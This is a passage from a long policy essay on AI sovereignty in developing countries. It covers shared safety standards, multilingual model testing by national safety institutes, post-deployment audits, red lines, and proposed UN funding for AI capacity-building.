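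Nobody has measured how much control governments lose by depending on AI suppliers or by signing treaties, and which loss is larger depends on the country and the treaty. A government that runs its tax office on one closed foreign model and has no substitute has given up far more control than it would by signing a treaty that required it to report serious AI accidents. But a government that runs several open-weight models on its own computers and can switch between them would lose more control through a treaty banning open-weight models than its suppliers could take away.

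A treaty alone does not reduce dependence. Cai and Guan suggest a cheaper remedy that any government could start on its own, which is to make its AI systems "exitable". The government would store its data in a form that another supplier could use and sign contracts that don't tie it to one company. Poorer states might get better terms by negotiating these contracts together.

### What national models cost

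Helberg (2026), in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, argues that countries that build their own AI duplicate technology that already exists elsewhere, and will stay a generation behind. He accuses the UN of encouraging them, citing the Secretary-General's phrase "irreducible minimum" for the computers, data and models that each country should have. Helberg represents a government that wants to sell AI to these countries, but his point about cost deserves an answer.

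The figures support him on frontier models. India's mission has about $1.25 billion over five years. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, and at that rate India's five-year budget would last less than two days. The comparison is rough, since the Indian figure is public money and the American one is private investment in AI companies of all kinds. But if training a leading model costs $1 billion by 2027, as the projection cited by Okolo and Raji suggests, a single model would use four-fifths of India's budget.

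Brazil's 23 billion reais was worth roughly $4 billion when the government announced the plan in 2024, and that money also has to cover public services and other work. Ghana plans to spend $250 million on a national AI centre, about a quarter of the projected cost of one leading model. Rwanda has a $7.5 million agreement with the Gates Foundation to expand the use of AI in health, farming and education. Only the richest Gulf states could consider competing at the frontier. Media reports put the cost of one planned Saudi project at up to $100 billion.

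The cost also recurs, because AI is improving so quickly that a model finished this year will probably be well behind the frontier next year. The government would then have to pay for a new model or keep using the outdated one.

The duplication objection is much weaker against more modest plans. Cai and Guan think that India, Brazil and similar countries want a minimum of independent capability and are not trying to catch up with the frontier soon. They think this capability would also help these countries bargain with foreign companies. A country that adapts an open-weight model avoids most of the cost of training, because the original developer has already paid it. The adapted model also duplicates nothing if existing models work badly in the local language. For example, a Tigrinya speaker whose translation turns "antibiotics" into "insecticides" does not yet have the product that Helberg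 thinks countries are copying.

A national model is not always the best way to fix a language problem. A government could instead pay for good Tigrinya datasets and tests and publish them, so that developers everywhere could improve their own models. This would probably cost less and would improve the country's ability to judge AI systems, but the country would depend on foreign companies to use the data.

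A modest national model can also serve as insurance. If a foreign company withdrew its service, an older model on local computers might keep a hospital's records or a benefits office working. It would only need to keep such services running, so it would not have to match the most advanced models. Whether this is worth the money depends on how likely a cut-off is and how quickly the country could switch to another supplier. A country that can already download several competing open-weight models may do better to spend first on the computers and staff to run them.

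## Sovereignty and shared safety standards

Any AI model that a government buys, adapts or builds has to be tested for safety, and few governments can do all of that testing alone. Governments can divide the work by accepting a shared safety standard, a requirement or test procedure that several states apply. How much authority they give up depends on what the standard requires and who checks compliance.

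### What a standard could require

A shared standard could require developers to test models before release, report serious incidents and protect a model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The standard could also ban certain uses of AI. States that host frontier developers would give up different things from states that buy AI.

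| Requirement | State with frontier developers | State that buys AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Shares results, and perhaps the unreleased model; accepts delays after a bad result | Keeps untested models out of its public services |
| Incident reports | Discloses failures at its companies, including security weaknesses | Discloses failures in its own hospitals, banks and ministries |
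| Protection of weights | Lets someone check its companies' security | Accepts the same checks at data centres on its territory; may lose access to future open-weight models |
| Limits on uses | Stops its companies from selling some systems | Gives up those uses itself, including by its police |

In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business asked for binding rules requiring companies to disclose risks before deployment and to accept independent audits and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

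In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI models capable of cyberattacks. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the body would set standards for containing these models and keep a register of significant security incidents. The scientists also wanted developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

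The scientists want the register to become public eventually. Keeping it closed at first would give companies time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it, but a hospital in Peru would get no warning unless Peru's government had access.

### A health ministry with three languages

Suppose a health ministry in East Africa opens a telephone line on which a foreign company's model answers patients' questions in English, Kiswahili and Luo. The ministry has written its own instructions for the model and connected it to the national treatment guidelines. Only two of the ministry's officials understand AI.

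An international test report could show a ministry whether an AI model helps people make weapons or break into computers, how easily users can bypass its safeguards through prompts, and whether it reveals private information. The ministry could not measure most of this itself and does not need to, because the results are much the same in every country. But the report would cover only the languages the testers chose and the version of the model they had, tested without the ministry's own instructions and guidelines.

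The ministry would have to test the rest locally. Its staff would need to check whether the model correctly interprets Luo speakers' descriptions of symptoms, recommends drugs that the clinics stock, and recognises an emergency when a caller mixes two languages. They would also need to check that someone answers when the model refers a caller to a nurse.

The number of harmful answers is the sum, across all three languages, of the number of answers in each language multiplied by its error rate. All figures in this table are illustrative.

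| Language | Answers a year | Harmful answers at the English rate of 1% | Actual rate | Actual harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300,000 | 3,000 | 1% | 3,000 |
| Kiswahili | 500,000 | 5,000 | 2% | 10,000 |
| Luo | 200,000 | 2,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2.3% | 23,000 |

A ministry that relied on a test conducted in English would expect 10,000 harmful answers and get 23,000. Luo speakers would receive a fifth of all answers but 43 per cent of the harmful ones. Halving the error rate in English would prevent 1,500 harmful answers, while halving it in Luo would prevent 5,000.

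In a rough local test, nurses could read 400 answers in Luo in about 13 hours, at two minutes each, and would find around 20 harmful ones. The true rate would then probably lie between 3 and 7 per cent, which is precise enough to show that answers in Luo are harmful more often than answers in English. Distinguishing the rate in Kiswahili from the rate in English would take a larger sample.

Real tests have also found differences between languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small open-weight model from Meta with 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3 per cent) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The whole experiment, including copyright requests not counted here, ran on a consumer computer in about two hours.

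These figures are rough. Software translated the requests and another small model judged the answers, so translation or judging errors may account for some of the difference. With only 75 attempts, the true rate in English could be as high as about 4 per cent despite the result of zero. The requests were also attempts to get harmful material, which few callers to a health line would make, so the ministry could not use the 9.3 per cent in its own calculation.

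### Four ways to share a standard

At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Bella Wilkinson of the London think tank Chatham House called global consensus on AI governance "a no-go" but thought countries could agree on some priority issues. Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026) records her advice to start with small coalitions and expand them later. Members of such a coalition could share standards in at least four ways without giving up their power to make law.

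Under a common minimum with national additions, states negotiate a short list of requirements, and each state writes them into its own law and may add stricter rules. Civil aviation works roughly like this. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, recalls that in 1944 governments replaced a patchwork of national rules with a single framework. A state that departs from an aviation standard notifies the others of the difference.

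The content of the minimum standard would matter most for the health ministry. The Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil society organisations, wants developers to back safety claims with failure rates for each language, and its *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also asks for separate rates by gender. Under such a rule, the company would have to give the ministry a failure rate for Luo or admit that it had none. However, two officials could not check whether the figure was true. The Alliance also fears that governments will weaken their rules to make them compatible, which would leave developing countries with poorer safeguards.

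Under mutual recognition of test results, states first agree on a test procedure and on which laboratories may use it. A laboratory in one country then tests a model, and regulators in the others accept its report without repeating the test. Each government still decides whether the result is good enough for the model to be used in, for example, its own hospitals. This approach saves the most work, and companies like it because they don't have to pass a separate test in every market.

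A regulator with few staff may accept a report it cannot interpret. It may not even see the test questions, since Canada's safety institute has argued that testers should withhold material that could help people build weapons. Recognition would also run mainly in one direction, with Kenya accepting British results long before Britain accepted Kenyan ones. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) points out that almost all the bodies that accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems, are in the Global North.

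A test that is valid in one country can be meaningless in another. When Canadian testers checked models' answers in Cantonese, one question treated T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, although its copyright in Canada had expired in 2016.

In joint testing, several institutes choose the risks together, translate the questions, run the models and compare the results. Each can then draw its own conclusions. A small regulator gains experience and can have its own language included in the test. But if a larger partner runs the models, the small regulator may be unable to repeat the test when a company updates its product.

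A country can adopt another jurisdiction's rules by copying a foreign law or accepting proof that a company complies with it. Companies often follow EU rules abroad without being required to, because one product for all markets is cheaper than several. Scholars call this the "Brussels Effect". A health ministry, for example, could ask a company for the documents it already prepares for European regulators, with almost no extra work for either.

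Critics cited by Okolo and Raji doubt that developing countries can enforce rules copied from the EU, or that those rules suit their societies. European regulators have no reason, for example, to ask about Luo, a language spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. Countries that copy the EU's law also have no vote on it, and the EU can amend it without consulting them.

A country that copies another's law can also copy its flaws. New York City requires employers to publish a yearly bias audit of hiring software, but fewer than 5 per cent of the employers covered had done so, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. A country that adopted the same law with fewer inspectors could expect no better compliance.

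The ministry could combine these options by asking for the EU documents, accepting a foreign report on weapons and cyberattacks, and spending its own staff's time on Kiswahili and Luo. At the same session in Delhi, a policy specialist from the Canadian AI company Cohere suggested that countries coordinate their procurement rules. If five health ministries put the same test requirements in their contracts, the supplier would have more reason to meet them, and the ministries could share the results for Kiswahili.

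### The network of safety institutes

The main group that tests AI jointly is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States had already dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*).

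The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members and place only Kenya and Singapore in the Global South. Singapore is a high-income country, so Kenya is the only middle-income member.

India announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025, with a plan to spread the work among universities and other partners, but it is not on the network's list. The network has nevertheless tested models in Hindi and Telugu, which hundreds of millions of Indians speak.

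**The multilingual test.** In early 2025 nine of the members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the procedure:

1. The institutes took 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.
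2. They translated the prompts into nine languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi, Malay and Telugu, though some languages got only part of the set. This produced over 6,000 new prompts.
3. Singapore's institute ran both models in all ten languages. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese.
4. A third AI model judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.
5. People who knew the language judged the answers too, and their verdict counted when the two disagreed.

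On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

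Both models did better on privacy in some languages than in English, so a ministry could not estimate safety scores for its own languages by subtracting a fixed amount from the English score.

In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category. The report does not name the models, so the health ministry cannot use this result to choose between suppliers, only as a reason to run its own comparison.

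The AI judge was a poor substitute for human reviewers in several languages. It disagreed with them on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. If a judge were that unreliable in Luo, its mistakes would outnumber the harmful answers in the ministry's example by three to one, so the nurses could not leave the reading to software.

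Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. They based the results on a single run in each language, and most languages had few reviewers. The models they tested were old by late 2026, so the method will be useful for longer than the scores.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined each member's role in the network's three published joint tests. The first was a pilot in November 2024, the second included the multilingual test, and the third, in July 2025, covered AI agents. In each, the institutes that led the test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

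Kenya's role grew over time. Its staff reviewed the Kiswahili answers in the multilingual test and wrote the analysis of them. For the test of agents, they also designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the tests. The automatic scoring of agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to notice its mistakes had little control over it.

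Money does not fully explain this division of labour, since Canada has no record of running models either. The documents do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. That would let Kenya move from contributing to other countries' tests to judging AI for itself, which is one thing governments mean by sovereignty.

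Simple tests need little equipment. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of processor time for a grant-funded study of speech recognition. A South African team studied sentiment analysis in local languages with university computers, rented cloud services and no outside funding. However, none of the five African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues examined had secured computing power beyond the end of the project, so a team that tested one model might not be able to test its successor.

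In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the French institute's advice for testers with limited resources. They should first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. The health ministry could follow this advice by reading 50 answers in each language before paying for a larger study.

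Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes linking the institutes to the UN panel. The link would give the panel access to model testing, which it cannot do itself. It would also give countries outside the institutes' network a way to learn about the network's results and suggest what it should test next.

### Systems already in use

Testing a model before release does not show how a system performs once a hospital or welfare office relies on it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard searched for independent audits of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and South-East Asia, and found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments in ten years. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector.

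Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that no institution is responsible for monitoring AI systems after deployment. Safety institutes study frontier models and dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but their mandates do not include this monitoring. Rich countries have the same gap, but their regulators, courts and commercial auditors partly fill it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that new safety institutes will not help a family whose welfare claim an algorithm has wrongly refused.

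Two of their own audits found problems that a test of the model alone would miss. One examined Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to deteriorate, using 2,874 patient records from one hospital. When the system flagged patients aged 18 to 39, it was right for 67.9 per cent of the men but only 39.3 per cent of the women. It also tended to underestimate the danger for young women.

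The other audit examined a system that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for their risk of harm. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children from low to high risk. But at the risk level that triggered an alert, the system identified only 73 per cent of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. The body that commissioned the audit never published it.

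The health ministry could make the same mistake. A supplier might truthfully report that 97.7 per cent of the answers in the illustrative table are harmless, even though the error rate for Luo speakers is five times the rate for English speakers.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for the audit organisation Eticas and so have an interest in their conclusion, which implies more demand for audits. Their claim about the institutes is still largely right. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, network members agree that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but have not settled how. Singapore's institute has since published advice on building realistic tests of systems. None of the three joint tests examined a system that a government was already using.

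The claim that the gap comes from a lack of funding rather than a lack of capacity is only partly convincing. Eticas completed thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with small teams and budgets, so the work is affordable. Brazil's AI plan allocates less than 0.5 per cent of its budget to oversight. But money would not have helped Amnesty International, which tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana and could not get access to it.

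A buyer can settle the terms for auditors' access and for publishing results before it signs. The health ministry could write into its contract that outside auditors may see anonymised call records, that they will repeat their tests after each major update, and that the results will be public. The company would not have to hand over the model's weights. Publishing the results would also mean publishing the ministry's own failures, and some governments will dislike that even more than the company does.

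### Red lines and moratoria

Some AI systems may be so harmful that they should not be used, whatever their test results. In April 2026 the Global South Alliance asked the Global Dialogue to agree on "red lines", uses of AI that every state would treat as unacceptable. Its *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also calls for moratoria on systems that pose unacceptable risks. Unlike a red line, which is meant to be permanent, a moratorium can end once adequate safeguards exist.

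The coalition's case rests on what it calls "ethics dumping", in which companies test experimental AI in countries that have no rules against it. A country with few inspectors cannot easily stop a foreign company from doing this or hold it responsible afterwards. If only one country bans a system, the company can move to a neighbouring country.

The Global South Alliance wants moratoria on certain AI systems to cover development, sale, procurement, deployment and cross-border transfer. The exporting country would then have to stop the sale, so enforcement would not depend only on the buyer. The Alliance's examples of such systems are those for mass surveillance and those that enable violence against women, such as tools for making sexual deepfakes without consent.

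Banning some systems outright is a good answer to the shortage of staff, since checking whether a government has bought a forbidden system is easier than measuring the error rate of a permitted one. But a ban would limit sovereignty more than any testing standard. Governments are the main customers for mass surveillance, and those that use it most have the least reason to sign. They would also argue about the definition, because a camera network that one government calls mass surveillance is ordinary policing to another. Governments could agree more easily to ban deepfake tools, but people can run these on their own computers, where no export inspector would see them.

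A ban can also be too broad. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for moratoria on procuring and using high-risk AI until safeguards and oversight are in place. Many laws would classify a health line as high-risk. If the ministry had to close it until the country had a working AI regulator, callers who now get correct answers would lose that help. The Global South Alliance instead asks for local evaluation before AI is deployed in health and education, which suits the ministry better.

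Red lines are most useful where a use is harmful even when the technology works perfectly. Greater accuracy makes a health line more helpful to its callers, but it makes a system for tracking journalists more harmful to them. The Global Dialogue cannot impose red lines or safety standards, since it ends in a summary by its co-chairs, but a group of willing states could start by banning the purchase and sale of a few clearly defined systems.

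### Whether frontier rules would lock in the leaders

Many people in developing countries suspect that safety rules would protect the companies already ahead. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance said in a joint statement in July 2026 that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity (CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*). The World Internet Conference accuses some countries of seeking strategic advantage through export controls and technological blockades.

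The economic part of the objection is that fixed costs burden small developers more than large ones. Suppose a standard requires $10 million of tests and security. That would add 1 per cent to the cost of a model that takes $1 billion to train, but 50 per cent to the cost of a $20 million national model. Leading developers could also influence the tests, since they know most about the technology and, as Okolo and Raji note, already set de facto standards. Newcomers would then have to meet requirements that fit their competitors' products.

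The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear-armed states and barred all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. India has always refused to sign it, arguing that it is discriminatory. An AI treaty that let the countries now leading in AI keep their most capable models but stopped all others from building similar ones would meet the same objection.

The usual reply is that frontier rules can be limited to models above a capability threshold. The $20 million model would fall well below it and its developer would pay nothing, while the leaders would bear the cost and might even slow down. Computing power is also a far larger barrier to newcomers than testing, since a country that can't afford $1 billion for computing would be shut out even without another $10 million for testing.

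A fixed threshold works for a while, but capabilities that only the leaders have today will become cheaper. A national model might cross the threshold within a few years, and its developer would then owe the full cost of compliance. Raising the threshold would not be safe if it marks a real danger, because a model that helps people make biological weapons is equally dangerous whoever built it. It would be better for public institutes to test smaller developers' models for free, which would keep the rule the same without burdening the poorest most.

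The reply is weaker on open-weight models. Many countries plan to adapt such models, and a standard that banned their publication would make these countries depend on a few companies' paid services. A narrower rule would let developers publish any model that passed a test for specific dangers, such as help with weapons. Whoever ran the test would decide which models the rest of the world could download. If only American and Chinese testers ran it, the two countries could block a model for commercial reasons and claim that it was unsafe. Middle-income states would have good reason to refuse such a rule unless their own experts helped to design the test and could check the results.

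## Capacity-building, access and funding as terms of cooperation

Before the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions and compared different groups' priorities. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, computing power, data and institutions a country needs to use, test and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to the UN announcement that IT-Online published. If the split is real, states that want shared safety rules may have to offer that help in return.

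### What the ranking can show

The consultation ran for six months from January 2026, with meetings by theme and region as well as a written form. CCG Delhi, an Indian research centre on technology law, reproduces the form's questions in its submission, and the OECD (2026) answered the same ones. The form asked which themes reflected the respondent's "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". Respondents could choose up to four of seven:

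- safety, security and trustworthiness
- capacity-building
- AI's wider effects, for example on society, the economy, culture and language
- interoperability, meaning rules that work together across countries
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and oversight by people
- open software, data and models

The question did not ask respondents to rank the themes, so the ranking presumably reflects how many in each group chose each theme. Respondents could choose both capacity-building and safety, and CCG Delhi did, along with interoperability and human rights.

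A very small difference could therefore produce the headline result. If 80 of 100 governments chose capacity-building and 78 chose safety, while 800 of 1,000 civil society groups chose safety and 780 chose capacity-building, governments and civil society would have different first choices despite almost agreeing. The UN's announcement gives no counts, so the real gap could be this small or much larger.

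A ministry asked about its own "active engagement" may choose the work it plans to do, even if it considers another problem more dangerous. The announcement also groups all governments together, so it does not show whether Kenya and Germany answered differently. The ranking is good evidence that governments widely want capacity-building, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that they care little about safety.

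### What states asked for on access

EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) identifies universal access to AI technology, together with each state's ability to set conditions for that access, as a recurring theme in governments' statements in Geneva. It describes this theme as the most likely to produce commitments.

Human rights were more divisive. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them. The G77 and China did not, and neither did Japan, Türkiye or a group of states that promotes cooperation on AI capacity-building. Uruguay chairs the G77, but the bloc's joint statement reflects what 134 governments could accept, which may be less than many of them want.

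Brookings reports that Guterres called in Geneva for "locked-in access" for developing countries. The phrase seems to mean access that a supplier could not later withdraw. Earlier in the year, the United States had restricted access to advanced models and then lifted the restrictions, which gave buyers reason to worry about losing access.

In their written account of the meeting, the co-chairs stressed the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI, not just access to it, and recorded calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

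The G77 had given a more detailed list in New York in April, when it commented on the draft programme. It wanted the Dialogue to discuss:

- money for capacity-building, infrastructure and developing countries' participation, including a Global Fund on AI that the draft had left out
- the energy, water and minerals that AI consumes
- AI's effects on jobs
- "unilateral coercive measures", the bloc's term for sanctions and similar restrictions
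- the accountability of companies and technology platforms

The bloc also asked for help with travel costs, and whether governments and companies would have a chance to arrange partnerships or pledges.

### Whether safety depends on capacity

Supporters of capacity-building often present it as part of safety. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety standard protects people only if someone can detect and stop violations.
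2. Much of that work has to happen in the country where people use the AI.
3. It takes trained staff, computing power, local data and a regulator with legal powers.
4. Many states have too little of these and cannot soon pay for more.

If so, states that want a standard to work everywhere should help to pay for capacity.

Whether a country needs its own testers depends on the risk. A well-equipped institute abroad can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and the result protects Peru even if Peru has no testers. But no foreign institute will check whether an AI health line gives safe answers in Luo after each update, so its safety depends on local capacity.

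In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, according to UN (2025), the Secretary-General's report on paying for capacity-building. The share without a working team of testers is probably higher, since a strategy is only a document. States without testers also have little influence over what others test. In a UN transcript, one speaker warned that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", because those with the most computing power have more say over which risks and languages testers examine.

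The argument also assumes that governments will use new capacity for safety, but evidence from rich countries gives reason to doubt this. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that 83 per cent of OECD members have a body responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before deployment.

Critics can read the demand for capacity in the opposite way, as a threat to safety:

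1. Negotiators have limited time and donors have limited money.
2. Most of what governments request would help them use more AI.
3. Wider use exposes more people to systems whose safeguards do not yet work.
4. Demands for capacity therefore push safety aside.

The requests are the best test of both arguments. The table lists the main ones from the co-chairs' summary and the G77's April statement.

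| Request | Helps a country use AI | Helps it test or control AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes | Only if testers get a share |
| Data | Yes | Yes, if some of it becomes a test set |
| Skills | Yes | Only if regulators and testers get training |
| Stronger institutions | Yes | Yes, if they include a regulator |
| Travel costs for delegates | No | Indirectly, through a say in standards |
| Accountability of companies | No | Yes |

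Most of the requests could serve either purpose. The G77 did not mention safety or ask for testers in its statement, which fits the critics' reading. But it was listing what the programme lacked, and safe and trustworthy AI was already one of the programme's four themes. A year earlier, the G77 had also asked for regular scientific reports on AI's risks. The Dialogue gave both capacity and safety a session, so the demand for capacity did not remove safety from the agenda.

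CCG Delhi connects the two more directly than the G77 does. It points out that most of these countries have limited capacity to assess risks independently, check sellers' claims or write evidence-based rules.

AI safety therefore depends on capacity in the form of testers, regulators and local test data, but this does not justify every data centre. Donors who pay only for computing power have no good reason to expect safer AI. Donors whose purpose is safety need to set aside part of their money for it. A $1 billion international fund that gave oversight the same share as Brazil's AI plan does would spend less than $5 million on it.

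### The UN panel's report on capacity

In November 2026 the UN panel published its second thematic brief, on capacity-building, the subject that governments had put first. Its main finding is that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. They can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build their own, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports. The panel considers the national productivity gains from frontier models uncertain. Narrower systems for particular tasks in health and farming already have documented benefits, according to the UN Innovation Network's online summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

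Boechat cites some of the brief's figures on the gap between countries in internet access and AI use. About two billion people, 24 per cent of the world's population, were still offline in 2026. Between April and June, 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, about 1.8 times the share in the Global South (16.2 per cent). The panel warns that neither access nor use guarantees good results.

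The panel found that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. A country can adapt an open language model at modest cost, using rented computers and carefully chosen local data. It can also check how well any system works in its own languages by using test questions written with native speakers. A good set of test questions can remain useful for longer than several models, while the chips bought for one of those models soon become outdated.

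The same native speakers can help build a system and test it, which supports the argument that capacity improves safety. The testers would have to keep their questions out of the training data, because a model trained on those questions would score too well.

But the panel goes too far when it writes that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by choosing narrower systems. A crop-disease detector cannot help anyone attack a power grid, but a government that uses nothing else is still exposed to criminals who use a frontier model from abroad. The panel does say that frontier models need effective safeguards before and during deployment, though a middle-income country that avoids these models still depends on others to provide those safeguards.

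Several months earlier, the South Centre, a Geneva research organisation of developing countries, had published *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026), an essay on what the panel should study. The essay proposes three priorities. Danish, who publishes under a single name, works at the South Centre, but the essay does not represent the views of the centre's member states.

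The panel should work out how much value AI companies extract from developing countries' data, and who gains and loses economically from AI. It should examine, for example, whether companies profit by replacing workers or by making them more productive.

The panel should assess how access to frontier models is changing, how countries pay for data centres, and whether existing ways of sharing AI's benefits work. Danish also wants indicators to track progress.

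**Fragmented governance.** The panel should map the many forums that discuss AI rules, and identify where they overlap and leave out developing countries' priorities.

The November brief meets part of the request on access by comparing several routes to capacity and what each requires. The request about data is harder to meet because the panel cannot calculate the value of Kenyan data, for example, unless researchers have already studied it. Danish also wants the panel to advocate for funding to help developing countries take part in AI forums, which would conflict with its mandate not to prescribe policy.

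### The proposed UN fund for AI

The idea of a UN fund came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended one in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". The same month, governments asked the Secretary-General in the Global Digital Compact for voluntary ways to finance capacity-building. He responded in July 2025 by proposing a Global Fund for AI.

The UN report sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, from tier 0, where electricity and internet connections may be unreliable, to tier 4, where countries develop leading models. The fund would mainly move countries from tier 0 to tier 1, where a country usually has a strategy, some computers in universities or ministries and a few trial projects. The report suggests an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, which would support a group of countries over two to four years.

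Much of this money would bypass the larger middle-income countries. According to the report, the recipients would mostly be least developed, landlocked and small island states. Among middle-income countries, Paraguay and Fiji fit this description, but Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria do not. More advanced countries would mainly get help with finding other funders and with matching donated services to their needs. The G77 has championed the fund for all its members, although some of the most influential would probably receive little from it.

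The sums are modest even for the intended recipients. The UN counts 92 states in the three vulnerable categories. Split equally among them, a $1 billion fund would give each state about $11 million, and a $3 billion fund about $33 million. Ghana's planned national AI centre would cost more than seven times that $33 million share.

The proposed sources of money are all voluntary:

- grants from governments and philanthropies, which would provide most of it
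- loans from development banks alongside the fund's grants
- donations by technology companies of 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions
- small contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges
- bonds that donor governments would repay over many years, so that the fund could spend the money early

To raise $1 billion, companies would have to apply the donation to $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate, or $2 trillion at the higher one. The report cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments made that charge compulsory, while a technology company could stop donating after a bad year.

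Donors could also tie payments to results. The report's model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and releases money as countries meet agreed targets. An AI fund would release money as countries reach "capacity milestones". The report does not define these in detail, so they might be numbers of computers and graduates, or a regulator that can test a model. Whether the fund improves safety would depend largely on which milestones it uses.

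The evidence on training shows why the milestones must be set carefully. According to the report, over 87 per cent of graduates of a German course for policymakers "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". But one official rarely implements a national strategy alone, and a country can have a strategy without having anyone who can regulate AI.

Other donors have announced much larger sums. African leaders resolved in April 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund for the continent. According to the UN report, several such announcements did not identify where the money would come from, and 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might receive nothing.

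The UN's own fund had not opened when the Global Dialogue met. On 6 July 2026, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that the fund would not be set up before the session beginning in September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026). She described the fund as part of UN80, the UN's reform programme. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the Assembly has approved the fund or whether any government has pledged money to it.

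### Two treaties that exchanged help for compliance

The proposed fund would give help without asking for any commitment on AI safety. Two older treaties linked the two.

#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out at first, because they did not want to pay for replacement chemicals to solve a problem that rich countries had mostly caused.

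In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Richer members pay into it according to the scale that the UN uses for its own budget, and they negotiate the total every three years. The fund covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance. If a refrigerator factory could replace its old equipment for $1 million, but needs $3 million for equipment that works without CFCs, the incremental cost is $2 million. (These figures are illustrative.)

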